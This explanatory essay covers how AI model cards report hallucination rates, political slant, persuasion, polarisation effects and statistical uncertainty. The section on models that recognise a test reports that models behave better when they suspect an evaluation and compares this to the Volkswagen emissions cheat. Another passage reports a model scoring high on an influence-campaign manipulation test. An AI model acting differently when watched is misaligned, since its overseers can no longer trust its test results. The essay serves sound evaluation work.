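The hallucination rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the launch announcement gave the rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. But a few points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this test and omits even the number of questions. The difference between 2% and 4% would be two answers if there were 100 questions, but about 200 if there were 10,000, which would be hard to explain as chance.

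Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more information about declining to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that part of the card, says that Anthropic tested the model on three sets of factual questions without web search and scored it by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. On a difficult internal set, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, so it got the other 27% wrong, which is 31% of the questions it attempted. The earlier Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

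In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This disclosure is helpful to anyone upgrading from Mythos 5, because a company whose staff rely on the model to decline rather than guess might need to add more checks, even though the net score has hardly changed.

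Tests without search can't show how a model handles breaking news, and short questions reveal little about how accurate a five-page report would be. A single headline rate also can't show differences between languages, which may be large. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages and found that the rate of false claims and non-responses was above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

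A model's answer to a basic factual question can change with the language. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asked models in September 2026 why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds without search, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. But for two questions about US elections, Policy Genome found no meaningful differences between languages in any of the seven models it tested. A developer therefore has to test its model on the subjects and in the languages that matter for its product.

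### Who decides what is false

SimpleQA avoids most disputes by asking only questions with one verifiable answer. Testers who want to cover politics or war have to trust somebody's judgement. NPR, for example, relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks. NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical, but Republican officials in the United States have accused it of bias against conservative outlets. NewsGuard also sells data that AI companies use to build safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need them.

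The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* criticises a NewsGuard report in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation 33% of the time. It objects that NewsGuard kept its prompts secret and designed two-thirds of them to provoke or assume falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that real users also ask leading questions, and that it gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request. Leading questions are a fair way to test how chatbots respond to them, but the result shouldn't be presented as the error rate for ordinary use. Testers can reasonably keep prompts private while a test is running, since developers could train on them, but could publish old ones.

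Testers and developers also disagree about how to score answers with caveats. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR doesn't count such responses as debunks. Google objected to NPR's method on the grounds that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. A model card can accommodate both views by reporting partly corrected answers separately, as long as the card defines where in the answer the correction has to appear.

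Relying on a single fact-checker is risky. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that measured chatbots only against the American site PolitiFact, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other fact-checkers. A tester could use only claims on which several independent fact-checkers agree, which would make the results easier to defend but exclude many of the claims that people argue about most.

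Some disputes are more about words than facts. Policy Genome found that Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian when answering in Ukrainian but rejected the label in French. The model acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages but defined "pro-Russian" more narrowly in French. An evaluator who marked either answer false would be choosing a definition. It is better to grade what the model says about the party's ties, and to check separately whether it explains what the label means and who disputes it.

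For other claims, the evidence changes over time. A report that is unconfirmed on Monday may be proven by Friday, but an answer that expressed doubt on Monday was still correct at the time. Testers should save the evidence available on the day of the test and grade answers against it. If they repeat the test later, they should update the reference answers and report the new result alongside the old one. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots may then be able to find articles debunking the claims.

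## Testing for political slant and polarisation

A model card can report three different things about a model's political effects. Political slant is a systematic difference in how the model treats opposing political views. Persuasive power is how far the model can change people's opinions. The model's effect on polarisation is whether it moves groups' opinions further apart or closer together, or makes the groups more or less hostile to each other.

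A result for one of these doesn't tell readers much about the other two. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), then discuss it with one of three imaginary chatbots and rate it again:

| | Opponents | Supporters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| After chatbot A, which argues for the policy with everyone | 36 | 74 | 55 | 38 |
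| After chatbot B, which agrees with everyone | 26 | 75 | 50.5 | 49 |
| After chatbot C, which gives everyone the best case for the other side | 37 | 63 | 50 | 26 |

Chatbot A is slanted and persuasive, but it slightly narrows the gap. Chatbot B flatters both sides equally, so it favours neither overall. It widens the gap from 40 to 49 but moves the average by only half a point, so a test of average persuasion would find almost nothing. A chatbot can also be slanted but persuade nobody if people ignore it.

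### Questionnaires and forced choices

The simplest slant test is a political questionnaire written for people. The model has to agree or disagree with statements such as "taxes on the rich should rise", and the tester converts its answers into a position on a left-right scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes such a test of seven chatbots. Only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

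Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to fill one in. The results also depend on the wording. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrasing the statements changed models' answers considerably.

Forced choices can also make a small leaning look like a large one. A model that leans slightly towards one party in every race will name that party every time if it has to choose. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that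 Convovo had used the developer interface, so the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's objection. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers about how to vote. But downstream developers use the same interface as Convovo did, so anyone building a voting guide on the model should take the 97% figure seriously.

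Writing tasks are closer to what people ask models to do. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a test of six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The models wrote just over 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, which the researchers compared with the parties' positions in that autumn's election. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The country and the tasks differ from Convovo's, but the results for GPT are compatible, because a model can write balanced texts when it is free to and still lean heavily one way when it has to choose.

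### Paired prompts from opposing sides

In a paired-prompt test, the tester makes the same request for two opposing sides, such as asking for a persuasive essay on the Democrats' health policy and another on the Republicans'. Each essay can be as one-sided as the user wants, but the model fails if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The nine types of task ranged from essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. On the first measure, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89%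 for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to GPT-5, because Anthropic tested its own models with the claude.ai system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. A downstream developer's system prompt could also change the score, as it could for harmful requests.

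Anthropic also used one of its own models, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. As a check, it regraded some of the answers with other models, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

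Scores for even-handedness can depend heavily on which model does the grading. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), models from three developers graded the same pairs of texts using a procedure like Anthropic's. One grader found 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another found 97.2%, so the failure rate was about 14% with the first and 3% with the second. The graders agreed on which topics were worst. With the grader used for the main results, gender, immigration and climate change scored between 60% and 75%. A model card should therefore give results by topic, which seem to depend less on the grader than the average does.

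A model can also help both sides of an issue but use a different tone for each. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked models to praise and criticise matching subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One grader looked for differences in framing, including extra caveats, harsher scrutiny and moralising on one side only. GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique.

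On Anthropic's public even-handedness prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, but on the framing test they scored 38% and 40.5%. The framing scores are averages of ratings on a three-point scale, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of the pairs were biased. The grader also had a list of 38 manipulation techniques to look for, which probably made it stricter. Still, a developer who reports only even-handedness scores could miss much of the difference that readers would notice.

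Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides consistently. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score on Anthropic's prompts from 82% to 98%. Developers can therefore change slant, at least partly, in post-training. Phan and colleagues warn that if the left-leaning and right-leaning examples used to define the middle are imbalanced, the method could build that imbalance into the model.

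### Scoring realistic conversations

OpenAI took a different approach in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, where 0 is best. Here is how each might appear if a user asked angrily why the army wasn't stopping an "invasion" at the border:

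| Fault | An answer with this fault |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Mocks the user for using the word "invasion" |
| Escalating | Agrees that invaders are overrunning the country |
| Giving a personal opinion | "I think we should send the army" |
| One-sided coverage | Lists only the arguments for sending troops |
| Unjustified refusal | Declines to discuss border policy |

Paired prompts might miss a model that inflames both sides equally, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for escalating. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The worst bias scores among its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

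Bias scores are hard to interpret on their own. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so a model card should include the reference answers' score for comparison. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of answers were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

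OpenAI, like Anthropic, used its own model to grade its own models. The test started with US English and left out web search, where the choice of sources could introduce slant. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the paper is less about objectivity than OpenAI's framing suggests. Two of the five faults, dismissing and escalating, do concern how the model responds to the user's feelings more than the accuracy of its account of the issue.

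### Language, wording and memory

Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write the case for a policy, the case against it and a neutral text, on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where the neutral text fell between the two one-sided ones. The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model explained 12%. The direction of the shift depended on the topic, so developers can't correct it with one adjustment for each language. Some of the effect may come from the translations, because every model received the same translated phrases.

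Differences in wording between requests on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88% of all the variation. A tester who uses one prompt per topic will therefore learn little about a model's usual position.

Answers can also depend on what a chatbot remembers about the user. For the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states asked the same election questions with memory on and off, just before the November 2026 midterms. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small, and the Algorithms+Elections Project describes its results as preliminary. But a test on a fresh account would not detect the shift, and a test that averaged over all users might not either, because the answers move in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans.

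### How far models can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

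A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points on average, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. These effects are large, but the researchers had instructed the models to persuade and paid people to take part, so the results demonstrate the models' capability without showing what happens when someone casually asks about a tax.

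Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But two versions of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Developers therefore need to repeat persuasion tests after an update, even if the model is the same size. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average.

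Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts and figures. Telling a model to do this produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

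When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. More likely, models make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly. Either way, a persuasion result should come with an accuracy rate for the same conversations.

Persuasion can also reduce polarisation. In these experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. If a model argued for the same position to both camps, opponents of that position would probably move further than supporters and the gap between them would shrink, as with chatbot A.

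*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that models' persuasive advantage over humans also holds in dialogue, not only in comparisons with written messages. But a high persuasion score isn't always bad, since a model that corrects a false belief is also changing someone's mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for separating beneficial influence from harmful influence.

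### Do agreeable chatbots drive people apart?

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and this could push opposing groups apart. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people and four political topics. After short conversations with agreeable chatbots, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users' ratings of a chatbot's bias are a poor test of slant.

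Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and rating a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without a chatbot, some after talking to an ordinary one and some after talking to one instructed to be more agreeable.

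Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more agreeable version had a weaker effect but didn't push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

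The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that a more agreeable chatbot leaves people further apart than a less agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from some they had made unusually agreeable or disagreeable. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that ordinary chatbots polarise people in a single short conversation. But few of the 30 decisions were political, and neither experiment covers months of conversations with a chatbot that remembers the user.

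Other researchers have deliberately used chatbots to reduce polarisation:

| Study | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 1,983 Americans | Talked to a chatbot posing as a Democrat or Republican, which agreed or disagreed with them | Hostility between parties fell most when a supposed opponent agreed; opinions on the issue didn't change |
| Hruschka and Appel, 1,035 people | Talked to a chatbot that opposed their most polarised views | Opinions became less polarised |
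| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 1,069 Americans | Talked about immigration with a chatbot playing a typical opponent, or debated cats and dogs with another chatbot | Animosity fell |

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, show why a card should say how a gap changed. They measured hostility as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. When a supposed opponent agreed with people, the gap fell by 5.3 points more than when a supposed ally did, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. When a supposed ally disagreed with them, it fell by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt colder towards their own. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. Every participant talked to a political chatbot, so the study can't show how any of the conversations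 compares with not having one.

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that counterarguments helped on average, but they may not work for everyone. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which drew on 336 people's conversations, suggests that moderates were easier to convince and that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees.

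Testers sometimes use simulated people to save money. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that the most popular chatbots all nudged users away from extreme positions. Hvylya explains in its summary of the analysis that these users were simulated. Simulated users are good for checking whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals different things, but they don't show whether real people change their minds.

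### A test that would catch a widening gap

To detect chatbot B, a tester needs people's opinions before the chat as well as after it. The tester first asks each participant to rate a policy from 0 to 100, and puts those below 50 in one group and those above 50 in the other. Within each group, the tester then randomly assigns half to discuss the policy with the chatbot and half to a control condition. Everyone rates the policy again, and each person stays in their original group even if they have crossed 50. The results might look like this:

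| | Opponents | Supporters | Change in average | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 → 31 | 70 → 69 | 0 | −2 |
| Chatbot | 30 → 26 | 70 → 75 | +0.5 | +9 |
| Effect of the chatbot | −5 | +6 | +0.5 | +11 |

The control group is needed because people who give a high or low answer once often give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Here the gap would have shrunk by 2 points without the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect is 11 points, not 9.

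The right control condition depends on the question. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using the chatbot with having no conversation, which measures the overall effect of using it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a chat about cats and dogs as the control, which isolates the effect of the political content.

Measuring small effects takes many people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 2,000 people split evenly across the four cells measures the effect on the gap to within about 3.5 points. That is enough to detect chatbot B's effect. Measuring the effect to within one point would take about 25,000 people.

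The test should use the chatbot as customers will get it, with its usual system prompt and no instruction to persuade. The tester should also ask how warmly people feel towards each side, since hostility can change even when opinions don't. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) used a related measure, the change in the gap between people's ratings of their own group and the opposing group. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

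### What current cards report

In an April 2026 post about elections, Anthropic says it runs its even-handedness test before each model launch. In its card for Claude Opus 5, it reports adding election tests with several turns. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and influence campaigns.

The last of these comes closest to a persuasion test. Anthropic asked a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to run an influence campaign, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was near the top of the test's scale and its targets were simulated. The model may therefore be good at manipulation, but the test did not measure how far it would sway real people.

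The card's table of contents has no heading for polarisation. Cost may be one reason, since such a test needs hundreds or thousands of people. The test needn't delay a launch for long, though, as Conlon and Schwardmann collected all their data in ten days. A developer that hasn't run one should state in the card that the model's effect on polarisation is untested, so that nobody takes a good even-handedness score as evidence about that effect.

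### What should count as neutral?

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Suppose one student asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that recent climate change is natural, and another asks for one arguing that people caused it. If neutrality means equal treatment, both students should get equally good essays. If it means balance, each essay should also mention the other side. If it means accuracy, the chatbot should tell the first student that the evidence contradicts that claim.

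Equal treatment leaves users free to explore any view, but it gives a false claim as much help as a true one. Balance exposes people to arguments they might not have looked for, though it can suggest that experts are evenly divided when they aren't. Accuracy avoids that problem, but facts alone can't settle how high taxes should be. The choice of standard also affects test results. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 nearly tied on even-handedness, but Opus mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 35%.

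Developers combine the three. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where there are multiple "legitimate" viewpoints. Someone still has to decide where consensus exists and which viewpoints are legitimate, and political opponents often disagree about both. Phan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful also made them lean left. Readers could take this as evidence of bias in the training data or as evidence that the facts favour the left on some issues.

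Aiming for the political middle doesn't avoid the problem either, because the middle is different in Sweden than in the United States. Phan and colleagues accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be what most people would agree on. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who study an issue before recommending a policy.

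The choice also has commercial consequences. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", and a US federal purchasing memo now addresses "unbiased" AI. Developers could tell buyers more by reporting accuracy on factual questions separately from equal treatment on questions of value. A debating club could then choose the model that argues both sides equally well, and a news service the one that most reliably corrects false premises.

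## Reporting test results so that others can rely on them

A test result applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions. If a developer publishes only a percentage, readers can't tell whether the test resembled their own use of the model, or how much the figure would change if somebody repeated the test.

### What should accompany a figure

| Detail | What the developer should give | Likely mistake without it |
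|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and date, and whether it is the released version | Relying on results for a different version |
| Prompts | Number and source, with an example and the model's answer | Taking an easy test for a hard one |
| Settings | System prompt, randomness, how long the model could reason | Expecting the same score from a cheaper setting |
| Tools | Search, files, ability to run code | Expecting the same accuracy without search |
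| Safeguards | Which filters were on | Crediting the model with a filter's work |
| Samples | Answers per prompt, number of runs, confidence interval | Treating a chance difference as real |
| Grader | Who or what scored the answers, and its error rates | Blaming the model for the grader's mistakes |
| Breakdown | Results by group and language, with the number of cases in each | Applying an average to a group for which the model does worse |
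| Tester | Who chose, ran and paid for the test | Taking the developer's own result for an independent one |

In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it had released. Even with the right version, a single setting can greatly change a result. On Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 failed about eleven times as often with no system prompt as with the claude.ai system prompt.

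Scores also depend on the format of the questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. When OpenAI tested o3, it asked for open-ended answers instead, to make the test harder and more realistic. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 60% of them and picks at random on the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of its random picks will be right. Without the options, it will score about 60%. OpenAI's version may well be the better test, but its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

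If a product has several safeguards, each needs its own figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* does this for an image generator. OpenAI used the consensus of ten grader judgements to decide which images broke its policy, then measured how many of those images each filter caught. Suppose 100 images break the policy. The filter on finished images catches 80, and the filter on prompts catches 70, including 12 that the image filter misses. Together they catch 92. A downstream developer can see that removing the prompt filter would let through 12 more bad images rather than 70.

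### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 500 test prompts, or 8%. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from chance. The usual formula, where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval here is 8% ± 2.4 percentage points, or about 5.6% to 10.4%. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

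The formula doesn't work when the model never fails, because it gives 0% ± 0. Testers can then use the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit for the true rate. With no failures in 500 trials, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. A company whose chatbot has 200,000 conversations a year could still have 1,200 failures. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

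Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent. If the 500 trials were ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the model nearly always answered a given prompt the same way, the test would provide little more information than 50 independent trials. The upper limit would then be close to 6%.

Intervals also help in comparing models. If one model correctly answers 450 of 500 questions and another correctly answers 460 of a different 500, the second is ahead by 2 percentage points. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the second model could be slightly worse. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually narrows the interval.

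A developer can also benefit from chance by testing many versions and publishing the best result. If ten versions with a true accuracy of 70% each take a 400-question test, the best one will score about 73% on average, provided their mistakes are unrelated. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies doing this on general benchmarks. A card should therefore state how many versions the developer tested.

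A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for a grader's mistakes or for prompts that are easier than the ones users write.

### Leaked test questions

Many benchmarks are on public websites, so developers can accidentally collect the questions and answers when they crawl the web. A model trained on this data may then answer from memory. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 70% of the others. Its overall score is 77.5%, but users should expect about 70% on new questions.

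To check whether test questions leaked into its training data, a developer can search the data for long strings of words from the test, then report the score with and without the questions it finds. The search won't catch translated or paraphrased questions. Outsiders can't search the data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. A large drop suggests a leak, although the new questions may just be harder.

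Keeping the questions private helps, but a tester who sends them to a model on the developer's computers gives the developer a copy. The tester should first get an agreement that the developer won't store the questions or train on them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so its results can make it look safer than it will be in use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in almost every case, a new model had considered that it might be in a test.

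This resembles the Volkswagen scandal, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning about misleading safety evidence. Software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

Developers can read the model's written reasoning and report how often it mentions a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs (2%). Its reasoning mentions a possible test in 600 runs, and it misbehaves in 3 of those (0.5%). It misbehaves in 17 of the other 400 (about 4%). The 4% figure may be closer to what users will experience, but the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

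Prompts from real conversations that users have agreed to share are harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented ones. After release, the developer can also check a sample of real use and report whether the failure rate matches the one in the card.

### A usable card for a child-safety classifier

A card for a much narrower model shows that specific results can help people decide how to use a model. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but they need a classifier to find new ones. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for such a classifier. ROOST makes free safety tools and was OpenAI's launch partner, so it has an interest in the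 classifier's success.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A platform with similar uploads that now uses the existing tool and reviews 10,000 flagged images a month could expect to review about 5,200 with the classifier, and could plan its staffing around that number.

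Two companies that used the classifier early reported their own results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Because they didn't confirm the other 28%, there is a strong reason to have a person check each image before the platform closes an account. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. A platform can't average these two figures, because the 72% is a share of flags and the 90% is a share of abusive material.

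ROOST adds that the card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be much lower in real use than in a test. Suppose a classifier detects 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them abusive, it makes 4,250 correct flags and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99.9%. On a platform that receives a million uploads, 100 of them abusive, it makes 85 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. A platform that planned its staffing from the test-set figure would have far too few reviewers.

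The most worrying result in the card is that the main signal detected only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). This gap is too large to blame on a small sample. Even if the figure for Black children came from only 150 images, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 69%.

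A platform could respond by lowering the score at which it flags an image. It would miss fewer abusive images but need more reviewers to check the extra false alarms. It could also rely more on user reports and other detection tools. ROOST notes that results are also weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested video, so a video platform would have to run its own trial first.

The reviewers include Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal for model cards. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap but expect it to investigate the cause and show an improvement. They also criticise the use of US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had asked in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* for error rates by skin tone, which would better show whether dark skin itself causes the misses.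 Because other providers don't publish cards, a platform that dislikes the 61.3% figure can't tell whether a competing classifier would do better.

### Can readers compare the results?

Test results are hard to compare even when every developer publishes a card. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), the newsletter Free Systems gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, and tried to condense the useful parts to the size of trading cards. Developers had often tested different things, and even when they used the same benchmark, they might have chosen different tasks, allowed more reasoning or given the model different supporting software.

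On several familiar benchmarks, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Harder tests can separate them, but Campsie and colleagues point out that switching to new tests makes it harder to compare new models with earlier ones. A developer can reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests for at least one release.

The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 sources from after release, mostly from outsiders (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025). They scored each one on seven topics, including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental impact. A topic got 0 if it wasn't covered, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.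 Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside tests averaged 2.64.

This probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for the seven topics and kept only the peer-reviewed ones, so those studies were likely to cover their topic in detail. A developer's report counted even if it didn't mention the topic. The scores measure how much detail a report gave, and a detailed report can still describe a bad test.

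Other findings are harder to explain this way. Reuel and colleagues found that some developers had reported less over time. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The average score across all topics, however, rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

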